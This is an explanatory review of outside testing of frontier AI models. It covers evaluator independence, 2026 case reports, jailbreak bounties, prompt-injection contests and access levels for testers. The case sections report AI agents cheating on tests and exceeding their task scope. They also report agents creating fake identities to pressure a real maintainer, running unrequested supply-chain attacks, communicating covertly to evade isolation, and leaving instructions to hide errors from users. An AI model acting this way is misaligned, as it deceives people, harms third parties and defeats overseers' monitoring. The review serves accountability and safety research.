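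An evaluator can be independent of a model's developer and still depend on another evaluator, as Kenya's role in the third exercise shows. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. The models' developers had no power over Kenya, but Adan and colleagues found no evidence that it could have rerun or continued the tests alone. Their definition of independence therefore requires freedom from undue influence by whoever supplies the infrastructure, as well as by the developer.

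Even the number of institutes that ran models overstates the number of independent checks for blind spots. In the language exercise, Singapore ran all ten languages. Japan and Australia each repeated one of them with the same prompts and nearly the same settings, so their runs could not uncover a blind spot in the prompts.

The later agent exercise added little variety in this respect. Kenya's ten tasks were the only ones in Singapore's part that an institute wrote from scratch. The rest came from public benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the two hijacking tests that gave opposite results in the review by Li and colleagues. If those benchmarks share a blind spot, translating them into eight more languages would mostly preserve it.

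The institutes that never ran a model contributed annotators, without whom nobody would have known how often the LLM judges were wrong in Swahili or Farsi. But usually only one institute read the responses in a given language, so anything it overlooked would probably go unnoticed. In the English part of the agent exercise, however, Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's annotations.

Adan and colleagues caution that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully, so an institute with no record of running models may have done so anyway. Canada and Kenya may also have chosen to specialise in languages. Canada's position suggests that national wealth isn't the whole explanation. Three researchers agreed on the classifications by discussion and did not report how often they had first disagreed.

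They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring. That would bring in more varied methods but make results harder to compare, which is awkward for a network that wants common methods.

### Why unique findings remain uncounted

The network's exercises were well suited to its goal of improving its measurements. Two runs of the same test should agree, so a gap points to a mistake or a difference in settings. A translated test can show directly that a model behaves worse in another language. Counting unique findings requires a different design, in which two evaluators search the same model separately, list the weaknesses they find before comparing notes, and then work out which ones match. The usability researchers used this design with Hotmail and the hotel website.

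None of the network's exercises worked like that. The pilot compared scores on questions with known answers. In the two later exercises, only Kenya had the job of reading the Swahili responses, so a fault it reported in them would not be a unique finding in any useful sense.

The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise came closer, since both companies tested all six models. But they mostly tested different behaviours, and they published scores and selected examples instead of complete lists of weaknesses. Nobody can therefore count the weaknesses that both companies found, which capture-recapture requires to estimate how many both missed.

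Several institutes could run a suitable experiment without a developer's permission by testing the same open model. Each would spend the same number of days on it, choose its own methods, and submit its findings before seeing anyone else's. If the organisers first planted a few known weaknesses in the model, they could also measure how often each institute missed them.

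## Findings by institutes, nonprofits and academics in particular models

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence on leading models comes from case reports by single evaluators. Several reports from 2026 are detailed enough to compare the evaluator's findings with what benchmarks or the developer had already shown.

### A model that cheated on the test

METR measures AI agents by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning (the text it produces while working towards an answer).

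METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
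|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR's usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures may be too harsh, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most useful ones for estimating a time horizon of many hours. METR didn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

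On public benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a normal leading model. OpenAI reported that the model scored within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Nobody can tell from such a score whether a model cheated without checking how it got its points, as METR did. But OpenAI had already told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model tried to deceive people or get round restrictions, so METR may have measured a known tendency more than it discovered a new one.

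METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities failed, so it used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but any blind spot in OpenAI's benchmarks would affect METR's judgement too.

METR did not report that OpenAI changed the model in response. The measurement problem also extended beyond that model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

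### Agents on the live internet

In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to compare an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. It had agents running on seven models attempt the challenge 122 times in total. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse.

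AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
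|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 showed the behaviour in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol also used a credential that another company's agent had left in public, as OpenAI (2026) explained in its reply. A single persistent agent may therefore have caused the behaviour in several of the ten runs, and repeating the exercise could give a very different rate. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

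AISI's own mistakes contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. These mistakes don't fully explain the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

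The internet access exposed something new, because a test on a closed network could not have shown an agent trying to deceive a real maintainer. But AISI had not allowed access for that purpose, and the challenge's scoring did not reveal the behaviour, which was the most important result. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

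OpenAI replied on 4 August, the day after AISI informed it. It stressed that the incident did not happen under ordinary conditions of use and promised to review how it agrees internet access, monitoring and other terms with outside testers. AISI said it was investigating further with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The most concrete changes were to AISI's own methods. It began to build tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also planned an outside review of the incident by METR, though none of these measures makes the models themselves behave better.

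### A simulated attack by GPT-6 Astra

AISI later measured similar behaviour in a full simulation. It gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a cyber task, again with the developer's cyber filters off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The Next Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

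OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card, the document that describes a model's capabilities and safety tests, that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also found that Astra was significantly less likely to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

Both sets of results could be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday work and worse in a difficult hacking task with its filters off. AISI's figures also count completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. If GPT-5.6 Sol started just as many attacks but usually failed, its lower figure would reflect less skill rather than more restraint. Comparing how often each model started an attack would help to tell these explanations apart.

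Socket, a security company with a commercial interest in supply-chain attacks, criticised OpenAI in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* for leaving such findings out of its launch announcement. Socket acknowledged that OpenAI did describe independent evaluations of this kind in the system card. In these evaluations, Astra also created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without getting it. The outside finding became public, though less prominently than OpenAI's claim that the model was better aligned, and OpenAI still launched Astra.

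Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to what advocates of outside testing hope for, because an evaluator using a different test got a result that no one would have expected from the developer's headline claims. OpenAI could check whether the test made the difference by running AISI's simulation itself. If it got the same result, an outside body would have been useful for devising the test but not necessary for running it.

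### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face attack to understand what OpenAI's agents had done and why. Everyone involved already knew that the attack had happened, so the inquiry was not a search for an unknown weakness. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* how they spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, on seven questions agreed in advance.

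OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had received an impossible task by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

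To see this cooperation, the investigators needed the messages and the records of about 1,300 runs, including the agents' reasoning. A benchmark score for each agent would not have revealed any of it. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators took some time to catch these errors and expect that others remain.

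GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case played down plainly malicious behaviour. They couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. An outside investigator who relies on the developer's model in this way may inherit that model's blind spots, regardless of the contract's terms on independence.

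The investigators' requests improved the evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, and the investigators substantially revised their report. OpenAI also drew on their work for its own account of the incident.

The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, OpenAI's safeguards, or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR had wanted investigations of this kind to look for such root causes, and estimated that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The six-day inquiry produced a detailed account of what the agents did, but did not show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

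### When an outside evaluator agrees with the developer

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted-budget version of an AI engineering contest. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

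Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR's evaluation therefore seems to have confirmed Anthropic's view and found no new weakness. Because METR chose its own tasks, this is better evidence than re-running Anthropic's tests would have been. But five tasks cannot cover all of AI research, and Anthropic was able to edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

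METR did not assess Claude Opus 5.5's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds. A reader could easily miss this in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which mentions METR's testing in the same paragraph as the model's record score on the company's main alignment test. The system card reports a weakness that another of Anthropic's own tests found in an area METR had not examined. When working as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

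METR had been more critical earlier in the year, when it reviewed Anthropic's arguments instead of testing a model. Anthropic had argued in a February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. After reading the report and some unpublished material, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The risk could still have been as low as Anthropic said.

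Anthropic revised another report on the same model, about the risk of sabotage, after METR reviewed it. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised version that it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. Anthropic was probably responding at least in part to METR's comments. This is the clearest sign in these cases of a developer revising something after outside criticism, although Anthropic revised the report rather than the model.

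### Methods that lowered the estimate

Benchmarks can also make a model look more capable than it is in practice. Language models had scored well on biology benchmarks, which raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, then asked them to carry out a series of procedures from virus research in a real laboratory.

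Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core procedures, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These were about four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Combining results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

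The trial shows that access to a model with high benchmark scores does not automatically make beginners competent in the laboratory. It doesn't show that AI gives them no help, and it provides little evidence about people with training. Developers have not treated it as a reason to relax their precautions. Anthropic still assumes that Opus 5.5 has abilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, and released it with expanded biological safeguards.

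In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with machine learning researchers. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

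An automatic scorer can check whether code runs or a number has improved, but it can't easily assess whether research is credible. Coding benchmarks may therefore miss poor research judgement. The study also supports METR's view that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, without relying on OpenAI's scores. But it covers only two papers, and authors who have already answered a question one way may judge a different approach harshly.

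### Which cases reach the public

These reports are not a random sample of outside evaluations. METR lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, which was always OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. xAI has also given METR access to models, but none of the 15 reports covers an xAI model. METR may have used that access for other research.

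Selective publication can exaggerate how often outside evaluators find new weaknesses. Suppose that evaluators examine 40 models and find an important new weakness in four. They publish all four of those reports, but only six of the other 36. Someone who reads the ten published reports would conclude that outside evaluation finds such a weakness 40% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

Selective publication can also make weaknesses look rarer than they are. If evaluators publish all 36 reports that found no weakness, but developers block two of the four that did, readers see two weaknesses in 38 reports, or about 5%, instead of four in 40, or 10%. Without knowing how many evaluations took place and what happened to each, readers can't tell whether the published record makes models look better or worse than they are.

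Evaluators face pressure both to report striking findings and to avoid upsetting developers. An agent that invents people to deceive a programmer makes a more striking story than a model with unremarkable scores. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions in METR's June report that depended on confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review. In the Hugging Face inquiry, Wijk and colleagues worried that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

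The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, could have asked for an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. The public record therefore contains no findings from such a review, whether critical or reassuring.

Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they start, so others can see which results went unpublished. Hong and colleagues registered theirs, which makes their unexciting main result easier to trust. AI evaluators could do the same by announcing the model, the main questions and the planned end date. A developer that wanted to keep an unreleased model secret could delay the announcement until launch.

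### Known misses and simultaneous discoveries

Evaluators rarely go back to count what they missed, but the Hugging Face inquiry revealed one possible case. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR published its evaluation of one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June. METR described cheating and attempts at concealment, including trying to get another copy of the model to hide evidence, but did not mention message boards.

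This may not have been METR's fault. The researchers could have been thinking mainly of the internal model that led the attack, which was not the model METR evaluated, and OpenAI may have recognised the pattern only later. But METR was also reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported earlier incidents, and took this as a sign that the company would notice more dangerous behaviour. Less than two weeks after that report, agents in an OpenAI test were coordinating on a message board where the company did not expect them to communicate. METR had warned that ordinary pre-release testing couldn't establish whether models were merely getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring.

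AISI is auditing its earlier evaluations for behaviour like July's and may find more problems that it missed. If it publishes how many runs it checked and how many problems it had overlooked, the figures would be a rare measurement of an evaluator's miss rate, though only for the kind of problem that AISI now knows to look for.

An outsider may also be the first to find a weakness that others could have found. AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. But earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had already gone outside a test to attack Hugging Face. The day after AISI's discovery, the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI about another case of a model attacking a real website. AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in such evaluations, so another tester could well have seen the same behaviour within weeks. More capable agents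 explain this cluster of discoveries better than anything distinctive about AISI's testing does.

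## Bounties and public red-teaming contests

In those cases, small teams of specialists tested the models. Bounties and contests open the search for flaws to hundreds or thousands of people, but someone has to decide in advance which flaws earn money, and in a bounty the developer decides.

### How a bounty works

Anthropic pays outsiders to get past its classifiers, the filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), people apply through a form, sign a non-disclosure agreement and join on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. They get a list of harmful questions about biology and free access to the latest model with its current filters.

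Entrants look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that makes the model answer a wide range of harmful questions in detail. Anthropic scores the answers with its own rubric and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The winner can't reveal the jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

Secrecy makes sense here, since a published jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon, but it also removes a source of pressure on the company. In ordinary software security, researchers often warn a company that they will publish a flaw after a set period, so the company has to fix it quickly. Anthropic's rules set no deadline for repairs, and the company alone decides whether a jailbreak qualifies, so the entrants are external evaluators but not independent ones.

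OpenAI's biology bounty is similar. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to make ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions with a single prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement. That July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It didn't announce how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won.

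Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, and OpenAI's earlier rounds reserved the main prize for the first person to succeed. These rules avoid paying twice for the same information, but they give people little reason to report a flaw that someone else has probably found. If a developer encouraged duplicate reports and published how many people found each jailbreak, outsiders could use the overlap to make a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many such jailbreaks remain undiscovered.

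In an open contest, anyone can enter, everyone attacks the same models for a fixed period, and a leaderboard ranks the entrants. A developer that commissions a red team chooses the people and pays for their time, whether or not they find anything. The team can therefore spend a week on a suspicion that comes to nothing, which would earn a bounty hunter nothing. The team can also look into harms that nobody has yet defined precisely. According to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told a 2024 workshop that the company used outside red-teamers to discover new risks, and that their work led to new evaluations.

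### Results of four programmes

Anthropic and Gray Swan have published detailed results from two programmes each. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers an invited bounty and a public demonstration. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AISI, in which entrants tried to make AI agents break their rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one in which they tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions.

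| Programme | Entrants | Effort | Result | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype filters | 183 | over 3,000 hours | no universal jailbreak | up to $15,000 offered |
| Anthropic, public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | about 3,700 hours | one universal jailbreak and one borderline case | $55,000 paid |
| Gray Swan, agents, March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | over 62,000 successful attacks | $171,800 pool |
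| Gray Swan, hijacking, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successful attacks | $40,000 pool |

Anthropic's prototype withstood two months of attacks, but it also refused too many harmless requests. The company built a less restrictive version and tested it with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% worked without the filters and 4.4% worked with them. Anthropic then gave the public a week to try to make this version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four entrants got answers to all eight, none of them before the sixth day.

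The automated test had already shown that the filters let through about 440 of 10,000 attack prompts, or 4.4%. But Anthropic couldn't tell from that figure whether any single technique would work on every question. The public demonstration showed that one did. This is a more serious weakness, because someone making a weapon would need answers to many questions.

The two groups attacked different filters with different questions, so the result doesn't show that the public is better than invited experts at finding universal jailbreaks. Even under identical conditions, luck could easily explain it. If one universal jailbreak had turned up at a random point in the combined 6,700 hours, it would have had a 55% chance of falling in the public part.

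In the 2025 agent contest, entrants made all 22 models misbehave in each of the 44 scenarios. An automatic judge scored each attack first, and experts at AISI were available to settle appeals. In the hijacking contest, entrants succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark made only of those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score, even though contestants had hijacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that had worked on Opus, however, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A fixed set of attacks can therefore make a model look much more secure than it is if people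 wrote the attacks for a weaker one.

Gray Swan's public attack set has this limitation by design. To avoid helping criminals, Gray Swan released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but failed against every closed model in the study. Anyone who tests those closed models with the public set alone will get a reassuring result. Researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full set.

Not every success in the contest was a reliable finding either. Entrants tried most prompts only once, and many of the selected attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same models. Gray Swan had asked developers to turn off their extra filters, and most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning. The contest therefore tested the models themselves, while Anthropic's bounty tests the filters around them. A company that ran only one of these programmes could miss weaknesses the other would reveal.

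### Many entrants and few methods

The top 50 of the hijacking contest's 464 entrants made about 88% of the attempts and about the same share of the successful ones, so the contest was not equivalent to 464 different evaluators.

Contestants also reused attacks that worked. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but a copy with one word changed counted as new. When the organisers looked for near-copies, they found 63 successful attacks that one person had written from a single template. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

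The 8,648 successes are therefore a poor count of weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts by approach, checked the groups by hand and ended up with 27. That number depends on how finely they sorted, but there were clearly far fewer ideas than attacks. Successes also rose steadily with attempts throughout the contest, which could equally mean that people kept finding new weaknesses or that they kept reusing old templates. The number of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is more informative, because repeating an attack in the same scenario doesn't increase it.

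Still, the person with the template exposed a weakness that nine models shared. The main benefit to a developer of inviting a crowd may be a better chance of including someone like this, whom the developer may not be able to identify in advance by credentials. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

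That kind of outsider may become rarer. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The company now offers training for beginners. It also requires a person to direct any AI agent an entrant uses.

The contest had an obvious gap in its coverage of languages other than English. The organisers classified only about 1,550 of the 271,588 hijacking attempts, or 0.6%, as using another language or switching between languages. A quarter of a million attempts could easily have missed the Swahili fault, because entrants had no particular reason to look for it.

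Organisers can recruit people for what they know rather than rely on whoever volunteers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a challenge in Singapore that looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, and an American pilot run with NIST that any resident could join. Neither was mainly a search for the cleverest jailbreak. Such exercises are more likely than a cash contest to find weaknesses that only certain users would notice, though their findings are harder to score.

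### What the prizes leave out

Scoring rules affect which failures a contest counts. In most of the hijacking scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Of the attacks that made Claude Opus 4.5 take the harmful action, only 24% also met the second condition. The rest didn't count, although an agent that leaks someone's files has done harm even if it tells the user.

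Prizes also influence how people spend their time. The 2025 contest rewarded the number of successful attacks, the speed of finding them, and the first success against a model. Rewarding first successes encourages people to try models that nobody has beaten, while rewarding the total encourages them to reuse one good trick everywhere.

The sponsors have some influence over the targets too. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 contest, and Gray Swan also tests models for several leading developers. Anthropic proposed the earlier hijacking contest, in which its model did best. Entrants couldn't see which model they were attacking, so they can't have deliberately favored Claude. But developers helped design the scenarios, and may have left out problems they hadn't thought of.

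Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the hijacking contest between late 2025 and August 2026 and uses the contest as one test of the Beam model. The contest is therefore starting to serve as a common benchmark. New scenarios in each round make it harder for developers to train for the test, but every scenario still concerns hijacking.

Bounties are even narrower. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's biology bounty would pay for a report of the sycophancy that the two companies found when they tested each other's models.

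*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among policies that addressed AI flaws, 90% accepted reports about model theft, but only 45% accepted reports about harmful output, 27% about jailbreaks and 17% about hallucinations. Yet most of the public incidents involving these companies concerned harmful or false content. If many companies exclude the same kinds of flaw, adding another bounty with the usual scope won't help find them.

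Companies have practical reasons for these limits. It is fairly easy to check whether an attacker can take over an account, and a programmer can usually fix the fault that allowed it. It is much harder to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to deserve a reward, and retraining a model may not remove the problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's bounty covers three of its four categories of prompt attack, while complaints about content go through separate channels.

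The size of the rewards reflects this preference. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for a flaw in its software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak, though a more typical critical flaw in ChatGPT earns a base reward of up to $30,000.

Open-ended bounties also attract bad reports. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many unreliable reports, some written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. OpenAI now adds a 15% bonus for reports that let its engineers reproduce a software flaw. That should reduce false alarms, but it does little for concerns that are genuine but vague, such as a chatbot gradually making some users more isolated.

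Automatic checking has limits even when the target is precise. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the grader was itself a version of Claude, and it refused to grade about 10% of the answers to one question. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if graded again. It regraded the entries of the two people who had failed only the last question.

### Researchers without an invitation

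Someone who attacks a public model without permission may be breaking the developer's terms of service, and could lose their account or face legal action. Developers can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal. Anthropic explained in its account of the public demonstration that in normal use it could watch for and investigate people who repeatedly set off its filters, and an academic testing the filters would do the same. Entrants in Anthropic's bounty avoid this problem because the company has authorised their attacks, but in return they have to keep their findings confidential.

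Many researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour, meaning protection for people who look for flaws in good faith. Speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted both a legal safe harbour, which would be a promise not to sue, and a technical one, which would stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts. Developers have reason to attach conditions, such as prompt reporting and care with other people's data, because otherwise an attacker who got caught could claim to be doing research.

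*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) argues that a company's own staff can't cover every use of a system that about a billion people use in dozens of languages. Most large software companies already offer legal protection and rewards to people who report ordinary security flaws, and Google alone paid researchers $12 million in one year. In April 2025, Longpre found almost nothing comparable for other flaws in AI systems, apart from the first bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic. People who found these flaws tended to keep them to themselves, email one company, or post them on social media before anyone else could claim them.

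Protection for researchers has since spread unevenly. Some companies now promise in their disclosure policies not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. But this safe harbour may not cover a researcher whose target is out of scope, and jailbreaks usually are. The ongoing bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic accept applications throughout the year, so more people can get permission than under the earlier invitation-only schemes, but they still cover only the flaws the two companies want to hear about.

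Even a well-protected researcher may not know whom to tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that security testers had settled rules for reporting software flaws, but that when he found flaws in AI, he wrote a paper and put it online. If hundreds of other companies use the flawed model in their products, it isn't clear whether he should warn all of them.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Recipients did not routinely pass reports on, so a person who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models had to report it five times. The first company to hear about a shared weakness may therefore fix it while its competitors remain unaware.

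They propose a single form, FLARE-AI, for sending the same report to several developers, security centres and databases. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and developed the form with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. It has only six required fields, plus others that depend on the type of flaw. The designers also had to deal with models that produce sexual images of children, because a researcher who saves such an image as proof could be breaking the law. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this.

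A shared form can get a report to the right people, but it can't make them fix the flaw, pay for the report or leave the researcher's account open. Reporting anonymously would reduce the risk for researchers, but only three of the 12 systems allowed it.

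## What evaluators are allowed to see

Most bounty hunters and contestants can only send a model prompts and read its replies. Evaluators who have an agreement with the developer may see much more, such as records of the model's training. The developer usually decides how much they see, so it influences which weaknesses they can find.

### Four kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews what access companies had given outside testers and what deeper access would allow.

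| Access | What the evaluator can use | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Looking for dangerous abilities, jailbreaks and bad behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise measurement, especially of rare answers |
| White-box | All internals, including the weights | Looking for signs of hidden behaviour inside the model, or retraining it to test its limits |
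| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, internal test results, staff | Checking the developer's claims, and finding what its own tests leave out |

Even black-box access varies a lot. Testers given the public version of a model can see what an ordinary user can get from it. If the developer instead switches off the filters and supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests, testers can see what somebody might get after defeating the safeguards. Testers who can also read the model's reasoning can better tell a real lack of ability from a refusal or deliberate underperformance.

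Grey-box access matters most for rare answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A grey-box evaluator, who can see the probability of each possible answer, needs to ask only once. But a rival could use these probabilities to work out details of the model's design, such as its size, so developers have a reason to withhold them.

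Some problems show up only when evaluators can see more than the model itself. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users. Someone testing only the finished model might see no trace of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes letting auditors see governance records and interview staff, because a company can create risks through its decisions as well as its models.

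### Time, computing power, staff and publication

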